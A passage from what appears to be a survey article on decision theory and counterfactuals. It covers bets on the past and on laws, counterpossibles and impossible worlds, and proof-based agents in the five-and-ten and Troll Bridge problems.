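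### Letting the question or the probabilities change

McNamara keeps Stalnaker's rule and argues that the context of a decision affects which worlds count as most similar. In his theory, the salient question must have the same answer in the nearest world where you take an option as it has in the actual world. Your options must not causally affect the answer, and every answer must be compatible with every option. In Newcomb's problem, the question is how much money the opaque box contains. In the law bet, the question is whether L is true, so L stays true when you suppose that you deny it.

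The bet on the past raises two questions that satisfy these conditions. In McNamara's version, you are almost certain of L, and the payoffs depend on a proposition H about the past. If L is true, H determines that you take Bet 2, and its falsity determines that you take Bet 1. If the question is whether H is true, Bet 1 is better in both columns. But you could also divide the possibilities like this:

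| | L is true | L is false, H is true | L is false, H is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | −1 | 10 | −1 |
| Bet 2 | 1 | 1 | −10 |

With probabilities of 0.99, 0.005 and 0.005, Bet 1 is worth −0.945 and Bet 2 is worth 0.945. The same rule gives opposite advice depending on the question. McNamara treats this as indeterminacy about which world is most similar, and he extends his theory to recommend Bet 2.

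His approach avoids Elga's proof because supposing the same act can give different probabilities in different decisions. Elga had mentioned this possibility and asked how the decision would determine which way of supposing to use. This is especially difficult to answer when a single choice combines a bet on the laws with a bet on the past. Without an independent answer, we might choose the way of supposing that gives the advice we already wanted.

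Fusco, in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, objects to a different part of the proof, Elga's assumption that you calculate with the same probabilities in both problems. She argues that learning what the prizes are can change how likely you think you are to do each act, and therefore what you think a predictor foresaw. She treats the laws as a very accurate predictor.

In her example, you live in Hoboken, New Jersey, and can stay there or take a free bus to Secaucus. A reliable predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if she predicted you would stay, or $15 in Secaucus if she predicted you would go. You start out 75% confident that you will stay and 75% confident that the money is in Hoboken. Staying is worth 0.75 × $10 = $7.50 and going is worth 0.25 × $15 = $3.75. On Skyrms's model of deliberation, you become steadily more confident that you will stay, and you do.

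Suppose instead that the predictor has put $20 in your bank account if she predicted that you would stay, and that $5 is waiting in Secaucus either way. Going is worth $5 more whatever she predicted, so you become confident that you will go. You start both problems with the same probabilities but finish with different ones. According to Fusco, Elga's proof shows only that the same final probabilities can't support both choices that a causal decision theorist wants. If you face the law bet and the Newcomb bet at once, and raising your hand or keeping it down settles both, you add the payoffs. Keeping your hand down is then better in every column only if T is larger than the prize for the law bet. Otherwise, CDT's commitment to taking both boxes doesn't determine your choice.

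Fusco acknowledges that her reply makes a modest exception to the idea, associated with David Hume, that what we believe is independent of what we want. Her reply also doesn't prevent the loss in Ahmed's bet. Bet 1 is better in each column whatever probabilities you end up with, so if you go to Secaucus for the extra $5, then by the same reasoning you would take Bet 1 and lose 1.

### Which theory takes which bet

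The table assumes that in the bet on the past you are certain of determinism, that in the law bet you are confident of L, and that Newcomb's predictor is reliable but can make mistakes. A dash means that the reply is not aimed at that bet.

| Theory or reply | Bet on the past | Bet on a law | Newcomb's problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT, on its usual reading | Bet 2 | affirm | one box |
| CDT with Lewis's miracles | Bet 1 | deny | both boxes |
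| CDT with Dorr's counterfactuals | Bet 2 | affirm | both boxes |
| Joyce's defence of CDT | not a genuine decision | – | both boxes |
| CDT with impossible worlds or a bet on our own world (Williamson and Sandgren) | Bet 1 | affirm | both boxes |
| The same, with selective CDT (Sandgren and Williamson) | Bet 2 | affirm | both boxes |
| Kment's rule | Bet 2 | affirm, with exceptions | depends on your confidence that the facts determine your choice |
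| McNamara's contextual CDT | Bet 2 | affirm | both boxes |
| Fusco's CDT with changing probabilities | Bet 1 | affirm | both boxes |

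## When the antecedent is impossible

In the bets on the past and on the laws, either action was possible, and the trouble came from the other facts the agent held fixed. Sometimes the action itself is impossible. Suppose a computer program decides whether the walker takes her umbrella, and on today's input it outputs "take". What a program outputs on a particular input is a mathematical fact, like 2 + 2 = 4. A faulty computer might display "leave", but there is no possible world where this program outputs "leave" on this input when it runs correctly. "If the program output 'leave', she would get wet" is therefore a counterpossible, a counterfactual whose antecedent could not be true.

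Lewis's and Stalnaker's theories make every counterpossible true. On Lewis's account, a counterfactual is false only if its consequent fails at some of the nearest worlds where its antecedent holds. If the antecedent holds at no world, nothing can make the counterfactual false. The Oxford logician Timothy Williamson, in *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics*, compares such sentences to "every unicorn is a fish", which is true because no unicorn fails to be a fish. (He is not the Williamson who wrote with Sandgren.)

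This result is hard to avoid if we use only possible worlds. Williamson assumes that the truth of A □→ C depends only on which of the possible A-worlds are also C-worlds. If there are no A-worlds, then none of them are C-worlds, whatever C is, so all counterfactuals that begin with A must have the same truth value. One of them, "if A were true, A would be true", is surely true, so the rest are too.

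### How a contradiction leads to everything

If the antecedent is a contradiction, or leads to one, we can reach the same conclusion without mentioning worlds. Three lines are enough:

1. The program outputs "leave", and it does not output "leave".
2. The program outputs "leave", or the moon is made of cheese.
3. The moon is made of cheese.

Line 2 follows from the first half of line 1, because an "or" statement is true if either side is true. Line 3 follows because the second half of line 1 rules out the left side of line 2. We could replace the claim about the moon with any other, so a contradiction entails every statement. Logicians call this the principle of explosion.

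An old story, told about both Bertrand Russell and G. H. Hardy, uses arithmetic to show how an impossible antecedent can lead to an unrelated conclusion. Someone asks for a proof that if 2 + 2 = 5, then Russell is the pope. Since 2 + 2 is also 4, it follows that 4 = 5, and subtracting 3 from each side gives 1 = 2. Russell and the pope are two people, and since 2 = 1, they are one person, so Russell is the pope.

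Lewis used explosion, the rule that a contradiction entails everything, to argue that any counterfactual with a contradictory antecedent is true. If A is a contradiction, A □→ A is true, and A entails any C. By the principle Dorr called Closure, anything entailed by what would have been true would also have been true, so A □→ C is true. Anyone who thinks some of these counterfactuals are false must give up Closure, the truth of A □→ A, or the classical logic used in the argument.

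### What this does to a decision rule

If the program cannot output "leave", then "if it output 'leave', the best outcome would follow" and "if it output 'leave', the worst outcome would follow" are both true. Stalnaker's rule multiplies the utility of each outcome by the probability that the action would lead to it. The outcomes for the walker were being dry but encumbered (5), wet (0), and dry and free (10). Someone who knows that the program outputs "take" gives each of the three counterfactuals about leaving a probability of 1, so

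EU(leave) = 1 × 5 + 1 × 0 + 1 × 10 = 15

This is more than the best outcome is worth, and three times the value of taking the umbrella.

The rule also goes wrong when nobody yet knows what the program will output. Let q be the probability that it outputs "take", and let the chance of rain be 0.6 either way. With probability q, leaving is impossible and counts for 15. Otherwise it has its ordinary value of 4. Taking the umbrella is worth 5 if it is possible and 15 if it isn't:

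EU(take) = 5q + 15(1 − q)

EU(leave) = 15q + 4(1 − q)

| Probability of "take" | Value of taking | Value of leaving |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 15 |
| 0.9 | 6 | 13.9 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 9.5 |
| 0.1 | 14 | 5.1 |
| 0 | 15 | 4 |

The more confident someone is that the program will choose one action, the better the other action looks. The same thing happens in Death in Damascus because of a predictor, but here it happens only because every outcome counts as following from an impossible action, including the best one.

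Conditional probability does not solve the problem. As Williamson points out, the usual definition of P(C | A) divides by the probability of A, which is zero if A is a contradiction. We could treat conditional probabilities as basic instead, but if A is true nowhere, it entails both C and not-C. Each should then have a conditional probability of 1, but the two are supposed to add up to 1. Imaging fails too, since there is no A-world to receive the probability of the other worlds.

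One could hold instead that counterpossibles are all false, or that they are neither true nor false. Baras, in *How Close Are Impossible Worlds?*, finds neither view in the literature in this general form. He thinks both have some appeal, because a speaker who says "if A were true" seems to presuppose that A could be true. Boris Kment holds a restricted version of the first view, that a counterfactual is false if its antecedent is logically impossible, though not if it is impossible in some other way. Williamson replies that we can sensibly say "if whales were fish, they would behave quite differently" to explain how we know that whales aren't fish, even to someone who already agrees that they couldn't be.

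Making all counterpossibles false would not repair the decision rule. Every outcome of an impossible action would then have a probability of 0, so the action would be worth 0. If q is 0.9, taking the umbrella is worth 4.5 and leaving it 0.4. Subtracting 20 from every utility should not change the advice, but it makes taking the umbrella worth −13.5 and leaving it −1.6, so the rule now recommends leaving it. If counterpossibles instead have no truth value, the impossible action has no expected utility, and someone who knows what the program will do has nothing to compare its choice with.

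### Whether any counterpossibles are false

Vacuism is the view that all counterpossibles are true. Most of its opponents, the non-vacuists, hold that some are true and others false. They appeal to examples, such as a pair that Bjerring adapts from the philosopher Daniel Nolan in *On Counterpossibles*. The seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes repeatedly tried to square the circle, which means using only a straightedge and compass to construct a square with the same area as a given circle. Mathematicians later proved this impossible. "If Hobbes had squared the circle, mathematicians at the time would have been surprised" seems true, but "If he had squared it, sick children in Afghanistan would have been thrilled" seems false.

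Williamson accepts that the sentence about the children seems false, but he thinks it is true. On his account, we usually assess a counterfactual by supposing its antecedent and judging whether its consequent would then hold. Once we accept that the children would not have been thrilled, we reject the claim that they would have been. This method is reliable when the antecedent is possible, but when it is impossible, we can conclude both that the consequent would hold and that it would not. His example is "if 289 were divisible by 3, 290 would be divisible by 3". Most people reject this, because the number after a multiple of 3 is never a multiple of 3. But 288 is divisible by 3, so if 289 were too, their difference, 1, would also be divisible by 3. Every whole number would then be divisible by 3, including 290.

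Williamson's best evidence comes from mathematical proofs. To prove that there is no largest prime, suppose that p is the largest, and let p! be the product of the whole numbers from 1 to p. Every prime divides p!, so none divides p! + 1, which must therefore be prime. But p! + 1 is larger than p, so it can't be prime. A mathematician can say both that if p were the largest prime, p! + 1 would be prime, and that if p were the largest prime, p! + 1 would not be prime. Both statements seem correct, although we would normally treat two such counterfactuals as incompatible.

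Williamson also argues that vacuism gives a simpler theory. It fits a neat definition of necessity, on which a statement is necessary if it would be true whatever else were true. If A is impossible, then not-A is necessary, so by this definition not-A would be true if A were. But A would also be true if A were, and A and not-A together entail any C, so by Closure any C would be true if A were. Non-vacuists have to reject some part of this reasoning.

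Some non-vacuists also restrict the substitution of one name for another, although non-vacuism doesn't strictly require this. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" both name the planet Venus, so if a rocket would have hit Hesperus, it would have hit Phosphorus. Berto, French and colleagues (2017), in *Williamson on Counterpossibles*, accept that if Hesperus had not been Phosphorus, Hesperus would not have been Phosphorus. They deny that if Hesperus had not been Phosphorus, Phosphorus would not have been Phosphorus, although the two claims differ only in one name. In response to the charge of complexity, they say that the usual rules, including Closure, still hold whenever the antecedent is possible. That protects ordinary reasoning well enough, but it is less helpful for deciding what to do, because someone who doesn't know whether an action is possible doesn't know which rules apply to it.

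Non-vacuists can explain the proofs about primes by appealing to context. In a mathematics lesson, the relevant worlds are those that obey the laws of logic, so any counterfactual that matches a valid deduction is true. In other conversations, we hold different facts fixed. Suppose a mathematician spends years trying to prove a conjecture that is false, and her university then denies her promotion. A colleague says that she would have been promoted if she had proved it. He holds the committee's standards fixed and lets the mathematics vary, and we can easily imagine another committee for which his remark would be false.

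Williamson objects that one could use context to dismiss almost any deductive argument. He adds that if there were a context in which mathematics could vary, we should shift to it when a proof reaches the absurd conclusion that a number is both prime and not prime, yet we still find the proof convincing. This is a fair point about proofs, but it doesn't explain away the colleague's remark, which isn't part of a proof. The appeal to context seems right about how people talk. It is less helpful for a program that reasons about its own output, because working out what the program does is mathematics and choosing what to do is not.

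### Worlds that could not exist

Most non-vacuists add impossible worlds to Lewis's theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impossible Worlds* describes these as ways things could not have been. A counterpossible is then true if its consequent is true at the nearest worlds, possible or not, where its antecedent is true. In the nearest impossible worlds where Hobbes squares the circle, mathematicians are surprised, while the children in Afghanistan are still sick and have not heard about it.

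The simplest way to construct an impossible world is to list the sentences that are true there. The list need not be closed under logic, meaning it can omit sentences that follow from the ones it contains. If it had to be closed under classical logic, any list with a contradiction would contain every sentence (by explosion), and all contradictory worlds would be the same. Berto and colleagues therefore let each sentence be true or false at an impossible world independently of the others, so "A and B" can be true there while A is false.

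There is an impossible world for almost any combination of antecedent and consequent, so whether a counterfactual is true depends on which worlds are nearest. Many non-vacuists count every possible world as nearer than every impossible one, so that adding impossible worlds doesn't affect counterfactuals with possible antecedents. Williamson and Sandgren could not accept this ordering when they used impossible worlds to keep a law true. Denying a law is possible, but they needed the nearest world where someone denies it to be an impossible world.

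We still have to rank the impossible worlds against each other, and this is much harder. One of the few detailed proposals comes from Berit Brogaard and Joe Salerno, whose worlds contain, for every sentence, either that sentence or its negation. They compare two impossible worlds in two steps:

1. Count the sentences in each world that contradict the relevant background facts. The world with fewer is nearer.
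2. If they are equal, count how many of the implications that we can know a priori, or without observation, each world preserves. The world with more is nearer.

Baras shows that, on this ranking, the strange sentence "If water had not been H₂O, it might have been H₂O" is true. If we add the sentence "water is H₂O" to one of the nearest worlds where water is not H₂O, we get a world where water both is and is not H₂O. This new world is at least as near as the old one, because the added sentence is true in the actual world, so it contradicts no background fact, and adding it removes no implications.

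One natural repair, counting the sentences in a world that contradict what its other sentences imply, cannot rank the inconsistent worlds. Baras proves that a world with one such conflict has infinitely many, because adding negation signs to a sentence produces endless further conflicts. The theory's verdicts then depend on which facts count as relevant background and which implications count as a priori. Since the theory doesn't say how to identify either, its user can choose them to get almost any result.

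The choice of which background facts to hold fixed matters in the prisoner's dilemma between identical programs. Suppose both programs in fact defect, and we ask what one of them would get if it cooperated. If we hold fixed the other program's defection, it would get 0. If we instead hold fixed that the programs are identical, both would cooperate and it would get 2.

### Bjerring's difficulty

Bjerring found a problem that doesn't depend on any particular ranking. It concerns worlds that, like Brogaard and Salerno's, contain every sentence or its negation. He considers intuitionistic logic, a rival to classical logic that does not assume that every statement or its negation is true. This logic still lets us infer A and B separately from "A and B", so the following should be true:

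If intuitionistic logic were correct and "A and B" were true, then A and B would each be true.

On the view Bjerring criticises, the nearest world for this antecedent breaks classical logic. He proves that an inconsistent world of this kind must contain at least one of these faults, for some sentences C and D:

- C and not-C are both true.
- "C and D" is true, but C is false or D is false.
- C and D are both true, but "C and D" is false.

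Suppose C and not-C are both true in the nearest world. Then the conditional "if intuitionistic logic were correct and 'A and B' were true, C and not-C would both be true" is true. But it should be false, because intuitionistic logic forbids contradictions as strictly as classical logic does. The other faults cause the same problem.

Treating several worlds with different faults as equally near doesn't help. No particular fault would occur in all of them, so we would avoid saying that any particular fault would have occurred. But each fault occurs in one of the nearest worlds, so we would have to deny that it would never have occurred.

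One solution is to allow incomplete worlds, which leave some sentences neither true nor false. Bjerring doubts that such worlds explain much if any list of sentences can count as one, because A and B could then each be true at a world where "A and B" is not. He prefers to give each logic its own family of worlds, closed under that logic. If the antecedent is that intuitionistic logic is correct, the nearest worlds are the intuitionistic ones, and whatever follows from the antecedent by intuitionistic logic is true there.

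This approach deals well with suppositions about logic itself. But the antecedent "the program outputs 'leave'" doesn't specify which logic or arithmetic the worlds should follow. If they keep classical logic and all of arithmetic, explosion makes everything true in them. To avoid that, someone has to decide which part of logic or arithmetic to weaken.

### How people reason from impossible suppositions

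Mathematicians and scientists routinely reason from impossible suppositions without concluding that every statement is true. They allow some inferences and tacitly bar others, so we can ask whether any of their practices gives a rule that an agent could follow.

A proof by contradiction can use any valid step and any established theorem. When the mathematician reaches a contradiction, she stops and rejects the supposition rather than using the contradiction to prove unrelated claims. This rule is clear, but it is a poor guide to action. An agent that supposed it would take an action, derived a contradiction and stopped would learn only that it won't take that action, not how good the result would have been.

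Torza (2026), in *Does Williamson's Suppositional Heuristic Have a Problem with Counterpossibles?*, suggests a rule that covers both proofs and ordinary suppositions. He proposes that people refuse to accept inconsistent statements under a supposition unless the supposition is itself inconsistent. If we suppose that a figure is a round square, we accept that it is round and that it is square. This helps explain how we can judge impossible suppositions correctly even if vacuism is true. But the rule allows conflicting answers in cases where an agent needs a single one.

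People also reason from conjectures that turn out to be false. The Mertens conjecture says that a certain running total over the whole numbers up to n always stays smaller in size than the square root of n. Mathematicians knew that if it were true, the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem about the distribution of primes, would also be true. In 1985 Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele proved the Mertens conjecture false. Mathematicians still accept the implication, which they had derived without assuming that the conjecture was true or false. By explosion, the false conjecture also implies that the Riemann hypothesis is false, but mathematicians don't bother to state that implication.

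Computer scientists reason in a similar way about whether P = NP. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check that quickly. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, every claim about what would follow if P = NP is a counterpossible.

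If P = NP, computers could quickly factorise the large numbers that protect much encrypted communication. A fast algorithm could determine whether a number N has a factor between 2 and k. We could then find the smallest factor by running the algorithm repeatedly and halving the range each time, which takes about 1,000 runs for a 600-digit number. This reasoning shows how to build a factorising method from the imaginary algorithm. It never assumes that P and NP differ, and it would be just as informative if someone proved that they do. Bjerring gives a related example from teaching. If a computer could prove every true mathematical sentence, Gödel's incompleteness theorem would be false, because the theorem rules out such a computer.

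These cases suggest that an agent should accept only conclusions it can reach without using the fact that the supposition is false, but this rule does not exclude every absurdity. The proof about 289 reaches one by using the fact that 288 is divisible by 3, without mentioning that 289 is not. We would also have to set aside some other facts of arithmetic, presumably those that would not hold if 289 were divisible by 3. This is Goodman's circle again, since we would need one counterfactual to decide which facts to use in assessing another.

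Idealised models in science also involve impossible suppositions. An engineer calculating the flow through a pipe may treat water as a continuous substance, although it is made of molecules and arguably has to be. She can infer pressures and speeds from the model, but she shouldn't infer that a pollen grain in still water would stop jittering, because collisions with molecules cause the jitter.

In early versions of calculus, the idealisation was openly inconsistent. Suppose a car has travelled t² metres after t seconds. To find its speed, we let a tiny extra time ε pass and divide the extra distance by it:

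((t + ε)² − t²) / ε = 2t + ε = 2t

Suppose an object travels t² metres in t seconds. To find its speed at 3 seconds, we divide the distance it covers in the next ε seconds by ε, which gives 6 + ε, and then drop the ε to get 6 metres per second. This treats ε as both nonzero, so that we can divide by it, and zero, so that we can drop it. A student who answered "any number you like", because a contradiction entails everything, would lose the mark. The method works if we treat ε as zero only after the division. We know that these steps are safe because the modern theory of limits gives the same answers without the contradiction.

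The engineer can likewise check her model against real pipes, but an agent can't check a counterpossible about its own choice this way, because it can't observe the result of an action it could not have taken.

Williamson's account of how people judge counterpossibles does suggest a procedure a program could follow. He describes the search for consequences as a race, in which we accept whichever of two contradictory answers we reach first and reject the other. But if we start from the fact that 288 is divisible by 3, we conclude that 290 would be too, and if we start from the remainder that 290 would leave, we conclude that it wouldn't be. A program that chose its actions this way could make opposite choices from the same facts, depending on the order in which it considered them.

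## Deciding by proof, and the agent that takes five dollars instead of ten

A program that compares its options might not need to know what an impossible world would be like, because it could search for proofs instead. The program that decides whether the walker takes her umbrella would look for a proof of a sentence such as "if this program outputs 'leave', she gets wet". The "if" is the material conditional, which is true whenever its antecedent is false, so the sentence's truth alone doesn't help the program choose. A proof might be more useful, because a program that can't yet tell what it will output has to derive the result from how the environment works.

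Soares and Fallenstein turned this idea into an algorithm called proof-based UDT. Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a family of theories that choose whichever policy, or output of the agent's program, looks best before the agent takes its observations into account. The agent is a program A() that outputs an action, and the environment is a program E() that contains the agent and outputs an outcome. The proofs use Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. PA can express claims about programs because we can encode programs as numbers.

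The algorithm works through a list of outcomes, ordered from best to worst:

1. Take the best outcome, o.
2. For each action a in turn, check whether PA proves "if A() = a, then E() = o". If it does, return a and stop.
3. If no action passes, go to the next outcome on the list and repeat step 2.
4. If the list runs out, return the first action in alphabetical order.

With this method, nobody has to decide which node of a causal graph represents the action. If E() runs the agent's program in two places, or runs a copy written in another programming language, the agent establishes that the copies match as part of finding the proof.

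### Twins, and a program that always outputs Low

In the prisoner's dilemma between identical programs, the possible outcomes for one agent are 3, 2, 1 and 0. The algorithm starts with 3.

| Outcome | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | no proof, because both would cooperate and get 2 | no proof, because both would defect and get 1 |
| 2 | PA proves it, so return "cooperate" | – |

Intervening on one agent's action produced worlds where one twin cooperates and the other defects. Those worlds don't affect the choice here, because Peano arithmetic can prove that the twins' outputs are the same.

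The algorithm is impractical because checking whether a proof exists requires a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any given program will ever stop. Soares and Fallenstein accept this because they want to define the best choice, not compute it. A more serious problem is that the algorithm needs a proof of a definite outcome. There may be no such proof when the environment involves chance, and PA may be too weak to prove the outcome when other agents are searching for proofs about the algorithm.

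Correct proofs can also leave the agent with a poor payoff. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein describe a game by Vladimir Slepnev in which a human and the algorithm each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise both get nothing. The human has heard that the algorithm is a very good predictor, so he writes 9. The algorithm can simulate him, proves that 1 is the most it can get, and writes 1, so it earns less because it is the better predictor.

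A more basic failure occurs when the algorithm analyses a simple program. Suppose the actions High, Medium and Low lead to outcomes worth 3, 2 and 1, and that A() always outputs Low. We ask the algorithm for the best action available to A(), and it happens to check Medium before High:

1. The algorithm looks for an action that leads to 3.
2. PA proves that A() outputs Low, and so proves that A() does not output Medium.
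3. A false antecedent implies anything, so PA proves "if A() = Medium, then E() = 3".
4. The algorithm returns Medium.

Medium is worth 2 and High is worth 3. The same thing can happen whenever PA proves that a program won't take some action. Soares and Fallenstein wonder whether the question was sensible, since a program that always outputs Low is not much more of an agent than a rock with "Low" written on it.

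The algorithm avoids this error when A() is the algorithm itself, which is possible because a program can contain a description of its own code. Suppose PA proved that the algorithm does not return some action a. PA would then also prove that a leads to the best outcome, so the algorithm would stop at the first outcome on its list. It could not return a, because then PA would have proved something false. It would therefore return another action that PA proves leads to the best outcome, and by taking that action it would get that outcome. If PA never proves that the algorithm avoids an action, no implication can follow merely from the action's impossibility. Soares and Fallenstein credit Tsvi Benson-Tilsen with this argument, which shows that the algorithm gets the best outcome that PA can prove it can reach.

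This protection depends on looking for good outcomes first. If the algorithm could prove an action impossible, it could also prove that the action leads to every outcome, including the best one, so it would favor that action. An agent that can act on a proof of a bad outcome lacks this protection.

### The five-and-ten problem

An agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and it cares only about money. Demski and Garrabrant write the agent and its environment as two programs, each of which can refer to the other's code:

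```
A():
    spend a long time looking for a proof of a sentence of the form
        "if A() = 5 then E() = x, and if A() = 10 then E() = y"
        where x and y are each 0, 5 or 10
    if there is a proof with x > y:   return 5
    otherwise:                        return 10

E():
    if A() = 10:   return 10
    if A() = 5:    return 5
```

If the agent searches for proofs for long enough, it takes the five dollars, even though the environment pays whichever amount it picks. We would expect it to find no proof that five is better and to take the ten.

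The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. For any statement P, if PA proves that a proof of P would make P true, then PA proves P. If □P stands for "PA proves P", the theorem is

□(□P → P) → □P

By Löb's theorem, PA can prove "if PA proves P, then P" only for statements P that it already proves. When P is "0 = 1", which is false, the conditional means that PA never proves 0 = 1, and so that PA is consistent. If PA could prove this, it would also prove that 0 = 1. So PA can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent.

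For the five-and-ten problem, let P be the statement "if A() = 5 then E() = 5, and if A() = 10 then E() = 0".

1. Suppose PA proves P.
2. The agent searches long enough to find the proof. In P, x is 5 and y is 0, so x > y and the agent returns 5.
3. The environment then returns 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. Since the agent returns 5, "A() = 10" is false. The second half of P is a conditional with a false antecedent, so it is true as well.
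5. P is therefore true if PA proves it.
6. Steps 1 to 5 use only logic and the code of the two programs, so PA can carry them out. PA therefore proves □P → P.
7. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P.
8. The agent finds the proof and takes the five.

A real search has to stop, so "PA proves P" should strictly be "the agent can find a proof of P". A comment on the essay *Troll Bridge*, discussed below, cites Andrew Critch's work for a version of Löb's theorem that covers limited searches.

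Each step is valid, and P is true. The agent takes five dollars and gets five, and it never takes the ten, so nothing contradicts the claim that taking the ten would yield zero dollars. PA also proves that if A() = 10, then E() = 10. The two statements about taking the ten don't conflict, because together they imply only that the agent doesn't take it. Yet the choice is bad, because the same environment would pay ten dollars to a program that simply returns 10.

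Demski and Garrabrant call such a proof spurious. It is a valid proof that an action leads to a bad outcome, but it works only because the agent doesn't take that action. A person who knows she will take the ten might think, just as absurdly, that she would have to be blind to take the five, but this does her no harm because she still takes the ten. The program's absurd belief is about the better option, and it keeps the program from ever testing that option.

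### Searching for longer, or being slightly unsure

This agent does worse with more time to think. If it stopped before finding the proof, it would take the ten by default, and a longer search makes it more likely to find the proof and take the five.

An agent may take the five even if its program treats both actions equally, instead of returning 5 when it finds a suitable proof and 10 otherwise. Suppose the agent looks for any proof about what each action yields, then takes the better action. If it tries short proofs first, it will take the ten, because the shortest proofs about this environment are the ordinary ones. But if we replace the environment with a program that always gives the same result and is much harder to analyse, the ordinary proofs become longer. A spurious proof can stay short because it can bypass most of the environment's workings, so the agent may find it first.

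Another suggestion is that a real agent is never certain what it will do, since its hardware might fail. Demski and Garrabrant give two reasons why this often doesn't help. If the agent is 95% sure that it faces the five-and-ten problem, the spurious proof can still work within that 95%. Even if a small chance of error gives every action a possible outcome, that outcome may be the wrong one to consider. For example, an agent might almost always take the left-hand path and go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects going right to end badly because it would be malfunctioning whenever it did so. If this is its only reason for going left, it may be avoiding the better path.

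### Doing whatever you prove you won't do

Vladimir Nesov proposed an early remedy. Before comparing its options, the agent checks whether it can prove that it won't take some action, and if it finds such a proof, it takes that action at once. This is known as playing chicken with the universe, or the chicken rule.

*A model of UDT with a halting oracle* builds the rule into an agent with three steps:

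1. If PA (or another formal system) proves that A() does not output a, return a.
2. For each action a, find a value u such that PA proves "if A() = a, then E() = u". If there is none for some action, give up.
3. Return the action with the highest value.

The essay applies this agent to Newcomb's problem. The environment program runs A() once to decide whether to fill the opaque box and again to see which boxes the agent takes. From the code, PA proves that taking one box leads to $1,000,000 and taking both leads to $1,000. The agent can't find any other value for either choice. If PA also proved that taking one box leads to $0, it would prove that the agent does not take one box. The first step would then make the agent take one box, so PA would have proved something false. The agent therefore takes one box and gets the million.

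The chicken rule also blocks the spurious proof in the five-and-ten problem. Suppose again that PA proves P, which implies that taking the ten yields 0. PA also proves that taking the ten yields 10, so it proves that the agent doesn't take the ten. Under the new rule, the agent then takes the ten. So "PA proves P" no longer implies "the agent takes the five", and the argument for P fails at step 2. Soares and Fallenstein's algorithm has something like this rule built in, because any action it proved impossible would appear to lead to the best outcome.

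One drawback of this rule is that the agent can't prove what it will do, even when the choice is obvious. If it proved that it would take the ten, it would also have proved that it wouldn't take the five, and the rule would then make it take the five. So the agent can't rely on proofs about its own later choices when it makes plans. The rule also makes the agent do something terrible if it ever proves that it won't. Sound reasoning would never produce such a proof, but a mistake in the agent's axioms or proof-checking could.

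*Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* argues that spurious proofs can return through facts that are closely tied to the action. Suppose an agent always pictures a number just before choosing it and at no other time. We might prove from a scan of its brain that it will picture 5, without first proving that it will choose 5. If it chose 10, it would have pictured 10, which contradicts what we know about it, so anything follows from its choosing 10. An agent with unlimited time could combine these facts into a proof that it won't choose 10, and the chicken rule would then apply. The objection is stronger against an agent with limited time, because it may reach an absurd conclusion about choosing 10 before it proves anything about its own choice.

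### Troll Bridge

The chicken rule keeps the agent from ruling out any action by proof, but it also gives the agent a strange possible reason for taking an action that it in fact avoids, which is that it had proved it wouldn't. That could happen only if the agent's logic were unsound. Abram Demski's essay *Troll Bridge*, which credits its results to Sam Eisenstat, describes a problem where this possibility determines the agent's choice.

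An agent wants to cross a river. Crossing the bridge safely is worth 10, and wading is worth 0. A troll under the bridge will blow it up, with the agent on it, if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason". In the first version, the troll does this if and only if PA is inconsistent, and the agent then gets −10. The agent looks first for a proof that some action yields 10, then for a proof that some action yields 0, and takes the first action for which it finds such a proof. If it finds neither proof, it wades.

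Let Q be the statement "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". The argument, with its assumptions in the order that Löb's theorem needs, is:

1. Suppose PA proves Q.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses. From its code, it does this only if PA proves that crossing yields 10 or that crossing yields 0.
3. PA then proves that crossing yields two different values, so it proves that the agent doesn't cross.
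4. A false antecedent implies anything, so PA also proves that crossing yields 10. The agent looks for this proof first and crosses if it exists, and PA can verify this. PA therefore proves both that the agent crosses and that it doesn't, so PA is inconsistent.
5. The troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
6. So if PA proves Q, then Q is true. PA can carry out this reasoning, so it proves □Q → Q.
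7. By Löb's theorem, PA proves Q.

The agent therefore concludes that crossing yields −10, proves that wading yields 0, and wades. If PA is consistent, as mathematicians generally believe, the bridge was safe.

### Whether the agent is right to refuse

Demski objects to this agent's certainty that the bridge would explode, when it should be unsure. The agent also seems to treat its choice as controlling whether arithmetic is consistent. He compares this with the smoking lesion, where an agent that conditions on its action gives up smoking because smoking is a sign of the lesion, just as crossing is a sign of bad logic here. He doesn't blame the agent for staying off the bridge, since it acts only on what it can prove and can't prove that PA is consistent.

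One commenter on the essay thinks the agent's reasoning looks sane in plain English. The agent reasons that if it crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and so proved its own consistency. Only an inconsistent reasoner can do that, so the bridge will explode. Another commenter agrees that this is the right inference for an onlooker who knows the agent's code and sees it step onto the bridge. But this commenter thinks the agent, which is still deciding, should consider only what its crossing would cause.

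Demski defends his objection with a chess example. A player sees that she can sacrifice her queen and force checkmate in four moves. She reasons that only poor players put their queen in danger and that a poor player would bungle the checkmate, so she decides against the move. Her reasoning is circular if the move looks foolish only because she expects to play badly after making it. In the discussion, Demski concedes that her reasoning would have some merit if she had an independent reason to think the move foolish. The agent that acts only on proofs may have such a reason, since it can't prove the bridge safe and would never cross unless its logic had failed.

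An agent that weighs risks is harder to excuse. In a second version, the agent assigns probabilities, including 0 to anything its logic refutes. If it gives crossing a probability of 0, the chicken rule makes it cross. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected utility, and wades if the two are tied. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule.

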